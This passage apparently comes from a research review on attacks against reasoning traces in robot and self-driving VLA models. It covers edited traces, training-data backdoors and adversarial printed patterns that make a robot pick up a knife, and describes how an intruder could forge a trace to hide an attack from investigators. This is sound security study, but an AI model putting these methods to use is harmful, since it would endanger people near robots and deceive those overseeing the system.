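The row for Alpamayo 1.5 matters most for security. Deleting its trace moved the path hardly more than paraphrasing it did, but putting a false decision in the trace moved the path by 0.639 metres. An attacker who can change the trace therefore has some influence over the path, even though the trace is dispensable in ordinary driving.

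That influence is limited. The shift is 19.46% of what blanking the cameras caused, and this was the largest effect of changed content in any of the models. However, blanking the cameras is an extreme comparison. The same edit moved the end of Alpamayo 1.5's planned path by about 2.1 metres. That would be more than half the width of a typical lane if it were all sideways, but we can't tell from the averages how much of it was.

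AutoVLA shows that agreement between a model's text and its path can be misleading. Its path ended on the side stated in its text in 66 of 74 cases on one dataset and 187 of 202 on another. Yet deleting the text affected the path more than changing the text's meaning. A likely explanation is that AutoVLA also receives a driving instruction, which could shape the text and the path separately. ORION, the fourth model, was also affected more by missing text than by false text. Reversing the decision in its text had no more effect than paraphrasing it.

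Alpamayo 1.5 has the reverse problem. Its path responds to edits, but the path ended on the side stated in the trace less than half the time. The measure is rather crude because Manalu and colleagues checked only whether the path ended to the left or right. Alpamayo's traces include small manoeuvres, such as nudging right around a stopped truck. If the road then bends left, a car could do this and still finish on the left. This may explain some of the apparent contradictions.

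Foutter and colleagues compared Alpamayo's output on 200 scenes before and after reinforcement learning, the stage at which developers reward the model for good output. An annotator judged whether the two versions' explanations differed in substance and whether each fitted the scene. The researchers then checked which version had planned a path closer to the human driver's.

Steering improved most reliably where the newer explanation was better than the older one. But it also improved in some cases where both explanations fitted the scene equally poorly, and in others where the older explanation was better. Where the two explanations were alike, speed control improved by similar amounts whether or not they fitted the scene. So the model could learn to drive better without its explanations improving. The 200 scenes, split among several categories, are too few to show how often this happens.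 Because nobody edited the traces, the results also can't show whether the text influenced any particular path.

### Training models to follow their reasoning

Developers have started to treat this loose connection as a defect. *Do What You Say* (2025) points out that the standard training method for reasoning VLAs doesn't reward outcomes that match the written plan, so the robot may pursue a different subgoal from the one in its plan. *From Reasoning to Action* (2026) describes a training method that adds explicit rewards for agreement among the reasoning, the motion and its predicted consequences.

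Foutter and colleagues built a critic called Pinocchio for the same purpose. This vision-language model with four billion parameters reads one of the five pairs at a time and estimates the probability that the two parts of the pair agree. Gemini 3.1 Pro labeled its training data. On a sample of 100 traces, Gemini's labels matched the majority of four human annotators in 87% to 95% of cases, depending on the pair. Pinocchio reached a balanced accuracy of 87% on examples outside its training data.

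The researchers then trained a driving planner on about 100,000 scenes, rewarding it for an accurate path, a well-formed trace and a good score from Pinocchio. They tested it on about 20,000 scenes from Germany, although all its training data came from the United States. Gemini rated all five pairs consistent in 61.4% of the planner's outputs. The rate was 57.5% for a planner rewarded by a general-purpose model for reasoning like an expert, and 43.4% for one rewarded only for accurate paths. The paper reports these differences as 4% and 18% improvements in faithfulness, but they are percentage points. The planner's path error was about 4% higher than that of the planner rewarded only for accurate paths.

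The gain came from closer agreement between text and motion. The planner's path matched its stated decision in 82.5% of cases, against 78.3% for the planner that learned to reason like an expert. However, its descriptions fitted the scene less often, at 69.2% against 76.9%. It followed its written reasoning more closely, even when that reasoning was wrong. Gemini labelled the critic's training data and also graded the final test, which may make the result look better than it is.

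Foutter and colleagues also inserted hazards such as fires and falling cyclists into 66 scenes. Their planner recognised the hazard and responded with a suitable path in 7.6% of the scenes, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo 1.5. They report this as a 1.6-fold improvement, but the difference is between about five scenes and about three.

Pinocchio rewards agreement, which a model can achieve without using its trace. Puthumanaillam, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *ARC*, train for dependence itself. They worked with π0.5, a widely used VLA, and found that after ordinary training on traces its actions changed little when they gave it a conflicting trace for the same image. To correct this, they replaced about 5% of the training traces with false ones and penalised the model whenever its action stayed close to the demonstrated one:

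L_cf = E[max(0, m − d)²]

Here d is the average distance between the model's action and the demonstrated action, and m is the distance beyond which the penalty disappears. The method, combined with a new trace format that states why an action is appropriate and what it should achieve, raised π0.5's success rate on 120 simulated tasks from 28.0% to 45.3%. The larger Cosmos3-Nano-Policy already responded to conflicting traces, and the penalty gave it no measurable benefit.

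### A better window and a stronger lever

A supervisor wants the trace to determine the action, because they can then read it to see what the robot is about to do and correct it to change what the robot does. An attacker who can alter the trace gets the same control. During training, *ARC* gives the model a false trace alongside a correct camera image and instruction, and penalizes it for making the right movement anyway. This training could both improve performance and make the model more vulnerable to a forged trace, although Puthumanaillam and colleagues did not test their models against an attacker.

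An unfaithful trace gives an attacker little to gain from editing the text, but it isn't a safe alternative because it also gives supervisors a poor view of what the robot will do. Song and colleagues mirrored the sideways part of a car's recorded motion and left its current state unchanged. The planned path switched direction, while the text still contained correct reasons for the original turn. The researchers found this contradiction in every sample they inspected. Anyone able to falsify that motion record could redirect such a car while the explanation on the screen remained reassuring.

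The trade-off is less rigid than it sounds, because the content of a trace like AutoVLA's can predict the motion while having little effect on it. A developer could in principle aim for a trace that predicts the action well but can't change it. The supervisor would then no longer be able to correct the robot through its reasoning, and the prediction could fail once an attacker disturbed the inputs, as it did for Song and colleagues.

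The software's layout also affects how exposed a trace that strongly determines the action is to tampering. In *ARC*, a separate vision-language model writes the traces, because the robot models were better at using them than at producing them. An intruder could therefore replace the text as it passes between the two programs. In one real-robot run, a new trace arrived about once a second while the controller ran at 15 cycles a second, so a single forged trace could have guided the arm for about 15 cycles.

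## Editing the reasoning trace directly

*Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (Trinh et al., March 2026, revised October 2026) measures what someone with write access could do to DeepThinkVLA by editing its reasoning trace. The main experiment uses the ten tasks of LIBERO-Goal, where the robot can tell which task to do only from words.

### The entity swap

A program searches a text for 29 object names from the LIBERO tasks and replaces each one it finds with a random name from the same list, leaving the other words unchanged. If it replaces "stove" with "cream cheese box", the instruction "turn on the stove" becomes "turn on the cream cheese box". In one run of the stove task, the edited reasoning trace described the stove's knob as being on the cream cheese and ended with "Turn the knob on the cream cheese."

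Trinh and colleagues tested four combinations of instruction and trace. Each task ran 60 times in every combination, which makes 600 episodes per row:

| Instruction | Trace | Success, all ten tasks | Loss in points | Success, stove task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Model's own | 97.3% | – | 100% |
| Correct | Names swapped | 76.5% | 20.8 | 60% |
| Names swapped | Model's own, based on the false instruction | 11.5% | 85.8 | 3.3% |
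| Names swapped | Correct trace supplied | 59.3% | 38.0 | 90% |

In the third row, the model reasons from a false instruction, so its unedited trace is also wrong. For the fourth row, the researchers queried the model twice at every step. They first gave it the correct instruction, kept the trace and discarded the actions. They then gave it the false instruction with the kept trace, and the robot executed the resulting actions.

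### Why the recovery shows that the trace matters

The third and fourth rows have the same false instructions and starting scenes. Supplying the correct trace raised success from 11.5% to 59.3%. Only the trace contained the correct goal. For example, an instruction to turn on the cream cheese box doesn't mention the stove, and the image fits ten different tasks. The trace must therefore have changed what the arm did.

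All ten tasks improved, by between 10 points (putting the wine bottle on the rack) and 86.7 points (turning on the stove). Trinh and colleagues had pre-registered this comparison. After measuring the other three conditions, but before collecting the data for the fourth row, they wrote down the test and how they would interpret it. If the trace had no effect, each task would be as likely to get worse as to get better, and the chance of all ten improving would be 1/2¹⁰, or about 0.001. The 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from 31.7 to 63.8 points. It is wide because there are only ten tasks, and repeating the episodes wouldn't narrow it, since the simulation gives identical results every time.

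The size of the gain is less certain than its direction. Feeding a trace back into the model duplicated the markers that open and close it, which doesn't happen in normal use. The researchers checked the effect of this duplication at a single moment by feeding back the model's own unaltered trace. The first action changed by up to 0.024, a noticeable shift given that its largest movement was 0.092. The effect over whole episodes is unknown. The duplication can't explain why the robot went back to the correct goal, but it could account for some of the failures in the second and fourth rows. The fourth row also removes a false trace and supplies a correct one at the same time. Pairing the false instruction with an empty trace would have separated these two effects.

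The researchers hypothesized that the model identifies its target from the trace and not from the instruction, so they expected the correct trace to bring success to within 5 to 15 points of the normal rate. Success was 38.0 points below that rate, which falsified the hypothesis under their pre-registered rules. The false instruction may still have had some influence, or the model may have performed badly because the two texts contradicted each other. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

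### How much damage a false trace did

An attacker who only wants the robot to fail does better to target the instruction than the trace. Swapping names in the instruction reduced performance by 85.8 points when the model wrote its own trace from it, about four times as much as swapping names in the trace. When a correct trace accompanied the false instruction, performance still fell by 38.0 points, compared with 20.8 for a false trace beside a correct instruction. Trinh and colleagues didn't test this second comparison for significance because they had calculated that ten tasks gave them only a 39% chance of detecting the difference they expected. The two edits also weren't quite equivalent, since the program swapped names in the instruction once per task but edited the trace afresh at every query.

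The 20.8 points probably understate what a deliberate attacker could do, because the program chose its replacements at random and most of the names on its list belong to objects that aren't in the scene. The researchers rendered five episodes of the stove task with an edited trace. In three of them the trace named a basket, a moka pot or milk, none of which was there, and the robot turned on the stove anyway. In the other two it named the cream cheese, which was on the table, and the robot went for it and failed. Five episodes can only suggest a pattern, but an attacker would pick an object the robot could reach.

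The experiment counted only whether the robot completed the original task, so it is unknown how often a false trace makes the robot carry out a different one. DeepThinkVLA could behave like either GraspVLA or MolmoAct. When Huang and colleagues mismatched the trace and the instruction, GraspVLA nearly always did the task in the trace, while MolmoAct rarely did.

The harm was much smaller where the scene already determines most of the task. In an earlier round of tests, swapping names in the trace lowered performance by 19.3 points on LIBERO-Goal, 6.2 on LIBERO-Spatial, 4.7 on LIBERO-Long and 3.2 on LIBERO-Object. Swapping names did the most damage of the six methods the researchers compared. The others included shuffling the trace's sentences, inserting random tokens and having a large language model write a plausible but wrong version. None of the edits adapted to the robot's behaviour,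 so the results don't show how well a more persistent attacker would do.

All of this comes from one model in simulation.

### What else an intruder could do

The experiment assumes that someone can edit the trace, which is hard to do in DeepThinkVLA. In normal use, a single call to the model generates the trace and computes the actions, so an intruder who can only intercept messages to and from the server cannot edit the trace before the actions are computed. Trinh and colleagues had to split the process into two calls, and an attacker would similarly have to change the software that runs the model.

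An intruder with enough control to edit the trace has stronger options. Changing the instruction did about four times as much damage in the experiment as editing the trace, and the intruder could also replace the camera image or load different weights. *FlipVLA* (2026) describes how an attacker can plant backdoors in a VLA just by flipping bits. Hiding or removing the trace would protect very little against such an intruder.

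Text could be easier to alter than motor commands when it passes between separate programs. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot models, Hi Robot passes written steps from a vision-language model to a separate low-level policy, whereas π0.5 predicts both the subtask and the motion in one model.

*τ0-VLA* (2026) describes a system in which forged text would do more harm. Its planner writes a subtask, which the low-level policy receives as its language command in place of the user's instruction. DeepThinkVLA still had the correct instruction beside the false trace, which may be why it succeeded in 76.5% of episodes. A low-level policy that receives only a forged subtask has no correct text to follow, so the 85.8-point loss from a false instruction is probably a better guide to the danger than the 20.8-point loss from a false trace.

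Forging text also takes less skill than forging motor commands. To make an arm pick up a knife by sending motor commands, an attacker has to compute a path to the knife and keep correcting it as the scene changes, at around 20 commands a second in LIBERO. An attacker who replaces the word "apple" with "knife" in the reasoning trace leaves that work to the robot's policy. The resulting motion would look normal for the robot, so a safety system that checks only speeds, forces and joint limits might not stop it.

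An intruder might also choose to edit the trace to hide the attack. If the log contains a correct instruction followed by a mistaken trace, an investigator could easily conclude that the model had made an error. This would work only if the log recorded the edited trace and nobody had kept the original.

### A plan that lasts the whole episode

A second robot model gives some support to the finding that edits to the trace affect behaviour. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *CoTinyVLA*, present a VLA with 0.9 billion parameters that writes a plan at the start of each episode. Before every action chunk it adds a short note giving the current phase, the state of the gripper and the next movement. The researchers replaced the plan in 40 simulated episodes, all of which the unmodified model completes:

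| Plan | LIBERO-Spatial | LIBERO-Goal | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Empty | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| Taken from a different task | 75% | 35% | 55% |

As with DeepThinkVLA, the damage was greater on LIBERO-Goal. But a false plan caused only two more failures in 40 episodes than no plan, and the two edits changed the model's movements by about the same amount. Lee and colleagues conclude that the plan's content affects the actions. The results show that the model needs a correct plan, but they are weak evidence that a false one can steer it, and the researchers didn't record whether the robot ever attempted the false plan's task. Deleting the notes as well as the plan reduced success to zero. That edit also changed the point in the network from which the model computes its actions, so the missing text may not be the only cause.

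The model seems to have come to depend on its plan without gaining much from it. In a separate set of training runs, a version that never learned to write plans scored 86.3% on a harder variant of LIBERO-Spatial, only 1.3 points below the full model. The full model lost 20 points on ordinary LIBERO-Spatial when its plan was empty. The two tests differ in difficulty, so the comparison is rough. Still, a developer worried about tampering could train the model without plans, keep the short notes, and lose little performance.

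CoTinyVLA also stores its plan as text and reuses it until the episode ends, which halves the time per decision. In 80 test episodes, the model produced 1,552 action chunks, or about 19 per episode, so one forged plan would affect about 19 chunks in a row. With DeepThinkVLA, an attacker would have to edit the trace again at each query.

### When a model has to continue false reasoning

A model might resist an edited trace by detecting that the trace contradicts the image. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (Zhao, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested this ability in vision-language models that answered questions about pictures, such as where a cat is relative to a sofa. The researchers began the model's reasoning with a false statement, for example that the image shows the cat to the left of the sofa, and let the model continue.

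Five open models, all trained with reinforcement learning from the same seven-billion-parameter base, became substantially less accurate. Two of them, VLAA-Thinker and Vision-R1, assigned almost no probability to the correct answer. Adding the words "But I think" after the false statement restored much of the lost accuracy. The models evidently still had the information they needed from the image, but tended to continue the reasoning already in the text.

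Some models resisted better, but they often gave the correct answer after reasoning that pointed to the wrong one, which would not reassure a supervisor.

Zhao and colleagues found that four closed models from OpenAI and Google lost less accuracy. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because outsiders can't write directly into a closed model's reasoning. The researchers instead put the false statement in the prompt and insisted that the model start from it. The closed models may have lost less accuracy because they are more robust or because the attack on them was weaker.

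Zhao and colleagues trained a base model on questions that sometimes came with a true or false caption, or with a true or false opening to the reasoning. Afterwards the model handled false captions almost as well as no caption, but it improved less against false reasoning. The researchers suspect that models treat a caption as outside information that might be wrong, but treat the opening of their own reasoning as something to continue. If the same holds for VLAs, developers may find it harder to protect the trace than the instruction.

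These tests are only partly comparable to the robot case, because the model kept writing after the false statement and sometimes corrected itself. DeepThinkVLA received a complete trace and generated the action directly, with no further reasoning text in which to correct an error.

### False reasoning planted during training

An attacker who can't reach the running system might instead plant a backdoor by corrupting its training. Researchers have shown that backdoors work well against robot policies, but the published attacks target actions.

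The attack in *BadVLA* (2025) makes a robot fail when a trigger, such as a red mug, comes into view. The attacker interferes only during training. On OpenVLA, the backdoored models completed at least 93% of LIBERO tasks without the trigger and at most 5% with it. The attack did not steer the robot toward any specific action. OpenVLA writes no reasoning trace.

In *AttackVLA*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tried to make a robot carry out a sequence of actions chosen by an attacker. They altered 4% of the training demonstrations, adding a trigger object and a trigger phrase and replacing the recorded motion with their own. When both triggers were present, three reactive policies performed the attacker's sequence in 58.4% of simulated trials on average. A real arm did so in 50% of trials, for instance by putting fried chicken on a plate when instructed to do something else. Without the triggers,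 the arm completed its normal tasks only 60% of the time, so an owner might have noticed that something was wrong.

Work from 2026 refines these attacks but does not target the reasoning trace. *TrapVLA* (2026) alters demonstrated actions so that the robot fails in a way the attacker chose. *!Imperio, smolVLA* (2026) uses a few poisoned episodes to link a trigger word to one fixed arm position. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (November 2026) takes control of whole movements after poisoning 1% of the data. It sorts earlier VLA backdoors into those that disrupt behaviour and those that impose a trajectory, with no category for reasoning. A year earlier, Li and colleagues had listed attacks on the chain of thought as a known type of backdoor in language models, but found that every existing VLA backdoor relied on poisoned training data. No published backdoor appears to target the written trace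 of a reasoning VLA.

Such backdoors exist for models that only produce text. *Unreal Thinking* (2026) describes one that takes over the visible reasoning and final answer of open-weight language models, and *ReShift* (2026) redirects the reasoning of vision-language models. *Detecting Chain-of-Thought Hijacking in Backdoored Multimodal Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes DarkMind, a 2025 attack triggered by a pattern in the model's own reasoning rather than in the user's question. On a robot, a backdoor like DarkMind could stay inactive until the trace reached a certain stage of the task, and it wouldn't need anything unusual in the room or the instruction to activate.

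Reasoning VLAs offer a new place to insert false data, because other models often generate their training traces, as a 35-billion-parameter model did for CoTinyVLA. Someone who tampered with that step could plant false traces without changing the camera images or the recorded motions. Later reinforcement learning of the kind used in DeepThinkVLA wouldn't necessarily remove their effect, since it gave no reward for true statements in the trace.

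But planting only false traces in the training data might defeat the attacker's purpose. Suppose some training examples combine a trigger object, a trace about the knife and a recorded motion towards the apple. A model that learns from them will write about the knife when it sees the trigger, and then reach for the apple. It has learned to ignore its trace when the trigger appears, which is when the attacker needs the trace to determine the motion. To avoid this, the attacker would have to poison the motions too, which existing attacks do successfully on models without traces.

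The obstacle disappears when the planner and the controller learn separately. The controller has learned only from correct plans, so it follows a false one. *BadDreamer* (2026) demonstrates a similar weakness in driving. The attack plants a backdoor in a world model, a network that predicts how a traffic scene will develop, and leaves the module that plans the car's path unchanged. In one example, an oncoming delivery rider vanishes from the predicted scene when the trigger is present, and the car continues towards the rider. With a clean world model, the same planning module steers away. Although the attack corrupts a predicted scene rather than a written trace, a text planner that passed false subtasks to an unmodified controller would create the same weakness.

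## Steering the reasoning through the camera image

An attacker who can't access a robot's software may still be able to leave an object on the table where it works. In *TRAP*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, Huang and colleagues designed printed patterns that make a reasoning VLA write a trace about an object the user did not name, and then pick that object up. The attacker influences the trace without being able to write to it directly. For example, when the user asks for a carrot, the model receives the instruction unchanged, but the arm reaches for a knife.

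### What the attack optimizes

Each pattern serves one pair of tasks, for example picking up an orange, which the user wants, and picking up a Coke can, which the attacker wants. Huang and colleagues first gave the model the attacker's task openly, with no pattern in view, and recorded its trace and its movements. These recordings supplied a target trace R* and a target action a*. The researchers then searched for a pattern that would produce the same trace and motion while the instruction still asked for the orange. Apart from some terms that make a printed pattern look less odd, the search minimizes

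L = L_trace + λ · L_action

with

L_trace = −Σ log P(r*_t | r*_<t, Õ, I)

Here Õ is the camera image with the pattern in it, and I is the user's instruction. The trace term is small when the model assigns a high probability to each token of the target trace, given the tokens before it. The action term measures how far the model's motion is from the target motion, and λ sets the weight of this term.

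The trace is a compact target for this search. Picking up a can takes many small movements, and the right one depends on where the arm is at that moment, so an attack on the actions alone has to produce a different wrong output at nearly every step. The box around the can takes only four numbers per camera view and stays in about the same place until the arm lifts the can. MolmoAct's path has at most five points. Once the trace points to the can, the robot's own policy generates the detailed movements, so the attacker doesn't have to specify them.

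Huang and colleagues narrowed the target further, to one part of each model's reasoning. In MolmoAct they attacked the path but not the depth tokens, because the depth of a scene is the same whatever the task. In GraspVLA they attacked the box but not the grasp pose.

The attacker does all this on a private copy of the model and never needs to see the trace of the robot under attack.

### Results on three models

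The simulated tests used five task pairs per model. For each pair, Huang and colleagues made one pattern from 25 arrangements of the objects, then tried it on ten new arrangements. An attack counted as successful only if the robot completed the attacker's task. For comparison, they tried random noise and a pattern made using only the action term.

| Pattern | MolmoAct | InstructVLA | GraspVLA | Average |
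|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.97% | 3.39% | 0.32% | 1.56% |
| Action term only | 9.68% | 6.77% | 0.00% | 5.48% |
| Trace term only | 49.52% | 4.03% | 69.04% | 40.86% |
| Both terms | 48.06% | 33.71% | 75.84% | 52.54% |
| Both terms, new arrangements | 48.00% | 31.60% | 75.20% | 51.60% |

Attacking only the actions achieved little more than adding random noise did. On GraspVLA it achieved nothing, which fits the earlier finding that this model always picks up the object in its trace, even when the instruction names another. An attack on the motion can do little as long as the box stays on the user's object.

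With the pattern in view, MolmoAct did the attacker's task 48% of the time, about as often as it normally does the user's. Without interference, it completed 50.40% of its tasks, in a set of ten that included these five.

### A changed plan without the matching motion

InstructVLA is the exception. The trace-only pattern made it write the attacker's subtask, but the robot completed that subtask in only 4.03% of trials. Its movements often became repetitive.

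The model's design helps explain this. InstructVLA's text can affect the motion only through the latent actions, which the action expert combines with features from the camera image. A pattern can evidently produce the right words but latent actions that the action expert can't use. When Huang and colleagues plotted the model's hidden features, those under the trace-only pattern lay far from the normal ones, while those under the combined pattern stayed close. The action term therefore seems to keep the model working normally as well as directing it to the attacker's object.

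Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization*, repeated the comparison on InstructVLA with five picking tasks, giving each version of the attack the same number of optimization steps. The robot completed the attacker's task in 8.8% of trials with the action term alone, 11.2% with the trace term alone and 64.0% with both. Neither term is very effective alone on this model. The trace term's large advantage in the three-model average comes entirely from MolmoAct and GraspVLA.

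Ye and colleagues also found that the original method's targets become outdated. The target traces and actions come from recordings, but the pattern changes where the arm goes, so the robot soon reaches positions that the recordings don't cover. Their method, TRACO, repeatedly runs the robot with the current pattern, gives the model the attacker's instruction at the positions it reaches, and uses the resulting traces and actions as new targets. This raised the trace-only result from 11.2% to 30.4% and the combined result from 64.0% to 72.8%. Outdated targets therefore caused some of the trace-only failures on InstructVLA.

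### The pattern does more than change the trace

In MolmoAct, the trace-only pattern seems to affect the motion in some way besides changing the trace. When Huang and colleagues replaced MolmoAct's trace with one for a different task, it did that task in only 12.94% of trials. The trace-only pattern reached 49.52%. The two tests covered different numbers of tasks, but an attack that worked only through the trace shouldn't do almost four times as well as replacing the trace directly.

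A likely explanation is that the pattern also affects the motion directly, because it is still in the image when the model computes its actions. Huang and colleagues show an attention map in which the pattern shifts MolmoAct's attention from the orange to the Coke can, and they suggest that it creates a false link between the words and the camera image. A model that has confused the two objects would draw the wrong path and make the wrong movements. In that case, the trace was useful mainly for designing the pattern, and only part of the pattern's effect came through the trace.

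Liu and colleagues ask researchers to separate attacks that deliberately optimize a model's internal reasoning from attacks that change it incidentally. This distinction may be less clear for MolmoAct, because an attack can optimize the trace and still produce much of its effect on the robot's actions without using the trace. An experimenter could measure this by leaving the pattern in the image but restoring the correct trace before the model acts. If the arm still moved toward the can, the pattern would be affecting the action without going through the trace. Huang and colleagues report no such test.

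### What the attacker needs to know

The attack requires the model's weights and gradients, and it is much less effective on a model that differs even slightly from the attacker's copy. The effectiveness of patterns made for one version of MolmoAct fell from 48.05% to 18.39% on another version. For patterns made for InstructVLA, it fell from 33.10% to 9.20% on a version that also receives the robot's own state as input.

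Huang and colleagues worry that if a company downloads a public model and retrains it privately, an attacker could prepare a pattern on the public version and use it against the private one. Their MolmoAct test is only indirect evidence of this, because it tested transfer from a retrained version to the original. They leave transfer between models with different designs to future work.

The attacker must also guess what the user will ask for. On the most successful task pair, rewording the instruction, for instance from "pick orange" to "grab the orange", lowered the attack's success rate only from 72.0% to 70.6% on MolmoAct, but from 67.4% to 25.1% on InstructVLA. Huang and colleagues suspect that the form of the trace matters, because InstructVLA reasons in words and MolmoAct in points on the image. Ye and colleagues found a similar drop on InstructVLA, from 64.0% to 24.4%.

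Huang and colleagues found it even harder to make a single pattern that triggered the same behaviour under several instructions about objects on the table. The pattern succeeded in 0.7% of trials on MolmoAct, 6.0% on GraspVLA and 25.0% on InstructVLA. The rates rose to 35.7%, 21.0% and 65.0% when the instructions had nothing to do with the scene, perhaps because no real object then competed with the attacker's. A household robot that hears varied but sensible requests would be hard to attack with this kind of pattern.

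The attack is also sensitive to small physical changes. Covering a tenth of the pattern at its centre cut the attack's success rate to 2.8% on MolmoAct, 20.0% on InstructVLA and zero on GraspVLA. On MolmoAct, the robot mostly did what the user wanted when the pattern filled about 1.9% of the image, hardly moved at 2.6%, and went towards the attacker's object only when the pattern was larger.

All the tasks were short, with the robot picking up, placing or moving a single object. Huang and colleagues chose them because current open reasoning models still struggle with longer tasks unless specifically trained for them. It is unknown whether a pattern could keep control through a task with several stages.

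### On a real table

Huang and colleagues tested printed patterns on a real robot arm running GraspVLA. They instructed the robot to pick up a carrot, while the attack aimed to make it pick up a knife. With the pattern lying uncovered on the table, the model's reasoning went wrong at least once in 13 of 15 trials, but the robot picked up the knife in only 5.

The gap is understandable because the attack has to keep working from the first movement to the grasp. If it had a 90% chance of working at each of ten steps, and the steps were independent, it would work at all ten only about 35% of the time. In practice the steps aren't independent. Huang and colleagues found that the pattern tended to lose its effect after large arm movements changed the camera's view. In other failures, GraspVLA drew its box around the pattern itself, possibly because the optimization had given the pattern some of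 the knife's visual features. The action expert's random starting point adds further variation.

In another set of trials, the pattern was used as a tablecloth, with objects standing on it. The robot picked up the knife in 19 of 50 trials with one version, and nearly as often (17 of 50) with a smoother version that looked more like an ordinary picture. These rates seem surprisingly high, given that GraspVLA's simulated patterns worked poorly when partly covered. The tablecloth had about six times the area of the uncovered print, which may have made up for the hidden parts.

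A success rate of about one in three is low for someone who wants to control a robot reliably, but it is high for a robot that hands things to people, because the target is a knife and the pattern can stay on the table all day.

### Redirecting a robot that writes no trace

*TRAP* tests its full method and an action-only baseline on the same three reasoning models. Targeting the reasoning trace works better than targeting only the actions in MolmoAct and GraspVLA, but the study includes no reactive policy, so it can't show that reasoning models are weaker than reactive ones. Huang and colleagues write that reasoning expands the attack surface and makes it possible to manipulate a VLA's behaviour. Their plain-language summary for the conference concludes more cautiously that making a robot's reasoning visible doesn't automatically make it safe, and the experiments do support that.

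Attackers can make reactive policies carry out a task of the attacker's choosing, so targeted control does not require a reasoning trace. In *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (June 2026), Puthumanaillam, Dongre and colleagues redirected robots with small misspellings in the instruction. In their main example, the user wants the bowl on the stove, but the altered instruction says "staove" and the robot puts the bowl on the plate. The altered text is not allowed to mention the attacker's target or tell the robot to disregard the original command.

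The search requires many queries to the model, but it uses only the model's actions and needs no gradients. For any camera image, a program can compare the model's actions under the user's instruction with its actions under the attacker's. It then looks for misspellings that bring the actions closer to those produced by the attacker's instruction. The program runs the most promising candidates in the simulator and uses the situations they lead to as test cases for the next round.

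Puthumanaillam and colleagues tested nine models on LIBERO. They counted an attack as successful if, at the end, the robot had done the attacker's task but not the user's.

| Model | Does the attacker's task when asked openly | Does it under the altered instruction | Characters changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 69.4% | 91.8% | 3.7 |
| MolmoAct | 82.1% | 93.4% | 3.1 |
| π0.5 | 91.7% | 97.5% | 2.6 |
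| Octo | 70.8% | 88.6% | 4.2 |
| SmolVLA | 85.4% | 94.7% | 3.3 |
| GR00T-N1 | 92.6% | 96.8% | 2.5 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 94.8% | 93.9% | 3.8 |
| π0-FAST | 82.9% | 95.6% | 2.4 |
| VLA-0 | 91.9% | 82.8% | 5.4 |

The attack rates cover only cases in which the robot completes both tasks when asked plainly, so they can be higher than the rates for open requests.

MolmoAct is the clearest example of a reasoning model in the group, and its 93.4% is almost the same as the 92.7% average of the other eight. π0.5 can also predict subtasks, although the paper lists only continuous actions as its output in these tests. The rest are reactive policies, and the attacker could choose their actions even though they had no reasoning trace to target.

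These numbers aren't comparable to the 48.06% that the printed pattern achieved on MolmoAct. Huang and colleagues counted every trial, including those in which the robot might have failed even if asked openly. Their patterns also had to work in new arrangements, whereas Puthumanaillam and colleagues searched for a separate misspelling for each fixed scene and tested it in that same scene.

Someone who controls the instruction could simply ask for the bowl to go on the plate, so misspelling the instruction is useful only for escaping notice. Misspellings are also fairly easy to remove, whereas a spelling checker offers no protection against a tablecloth in the camera image. On one LIBERO suite, spelling correction lowered the misspelling attack's success against π0.5 from 95.1% to 31.8%, and replacing each instruction with the nearest known task lowered it to 7.4%.

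### Printed patterns against policies without a trace

The study by Ye and colleagues gives a closer comparison because it includes image attacks on policies that write no trace. They tested five such policies on LIBERO, using patterns that covered about 3.5% of the image. When the patterns were designed only to make the robots' actions match fixed recordings, the robots completed the attacker's task in 46.6% of trials on average, with individual models ranging from 23.6% to 68.8%. TRACO raised the average to 53.5%. When the attacker could instead make faint changes to the whole image, which would require access to the camera data, TRACO reached 85.2%.

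In a test on a real arm, a policy without a reasoning trace was told to pick up a toy bee while the attacker tried to make it pick up a watch. The robot took the watch in 8 of 15 trials with a TRACO pattern and in 4 of 15 with the older method. GraspVLA's result with the knife, 5 of 15, is in the same range.

An attacker may not need the weights to make a robot perform a simple movement. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Han, Yao and colleagues (2026) used only the predicted actions of two reactive policies to design patterns that push them towards a fixed action, such as standing still. However, their success rate counts any failed task as a successful attack, whether or not the robot performed the intended action.

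Action-only patterns redirected policies that produce no reasoning trace in 46.6% of trials, but reasoning models in only 5.48% in one study and 8.8% in the other. Taken at face value, a reasoning trace makes the standard attack harder. The attacker then has to target the trace as well, and succeeds about as often as an action-only attack does against a policy without a trace. That would mean the trace changes what an attacker should target but does not make targeted attacks easier to design.

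This conclusion is tentative because the reasoning models and the others ran on different tasks, mostly in different simulators. MolmoAct and InstructVLA also fail about half their tasks without any attack, so a similar rate of hijacking could mean that they are easier to redirect relative to their normal success rate.

Ye and colleagues came close to a better test when they tried their existing patterns on a second version of InstructVLA that writes no trace. At most 12.0% of trials succeeded, but a fair comparison would have needed patterns designed for that version. The second version also receives the robot's own state as an extra input, so the trace isn't the only difference between the two.

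## Corrupted text, wrong reasoning and slow reasoning

An attacker needs the model's weights to make a printed pattern like those in *TRAP*. In May 2026, Teymoorianfard and colleagues published a cruder attack that doesn't require the weights. They corrupted the text input to NVIDIA's driving models Alpamayo 1 and Alpamayo 1.5, but not the camera images. They randomly changed the case of letters, scrambled words and altered single characters, but kept the text's meaning recognizable.

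An attack of this kind can make the trace wrong. It can also lengthen the trace, which delays the robot's decision even when that decision is sound.

### Which text the attack corrupts

Teymoorianfard and colleagues justify studying the attack by pointing to speech recognition and in-car dialogue systems, which often garble what a passenger says. But their main tests corrupted the models' system and user prompts, which passengers don't speak. *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the default prompts from NVIDIA's released code. One describes Alpamayo 1 as a driving assistant, and the other is an instruction to give its reasoning and then a path. Both are fixed sentences that come with the software, so an attacker would have to get into that software to corrupt them, and could then probably change much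 else.

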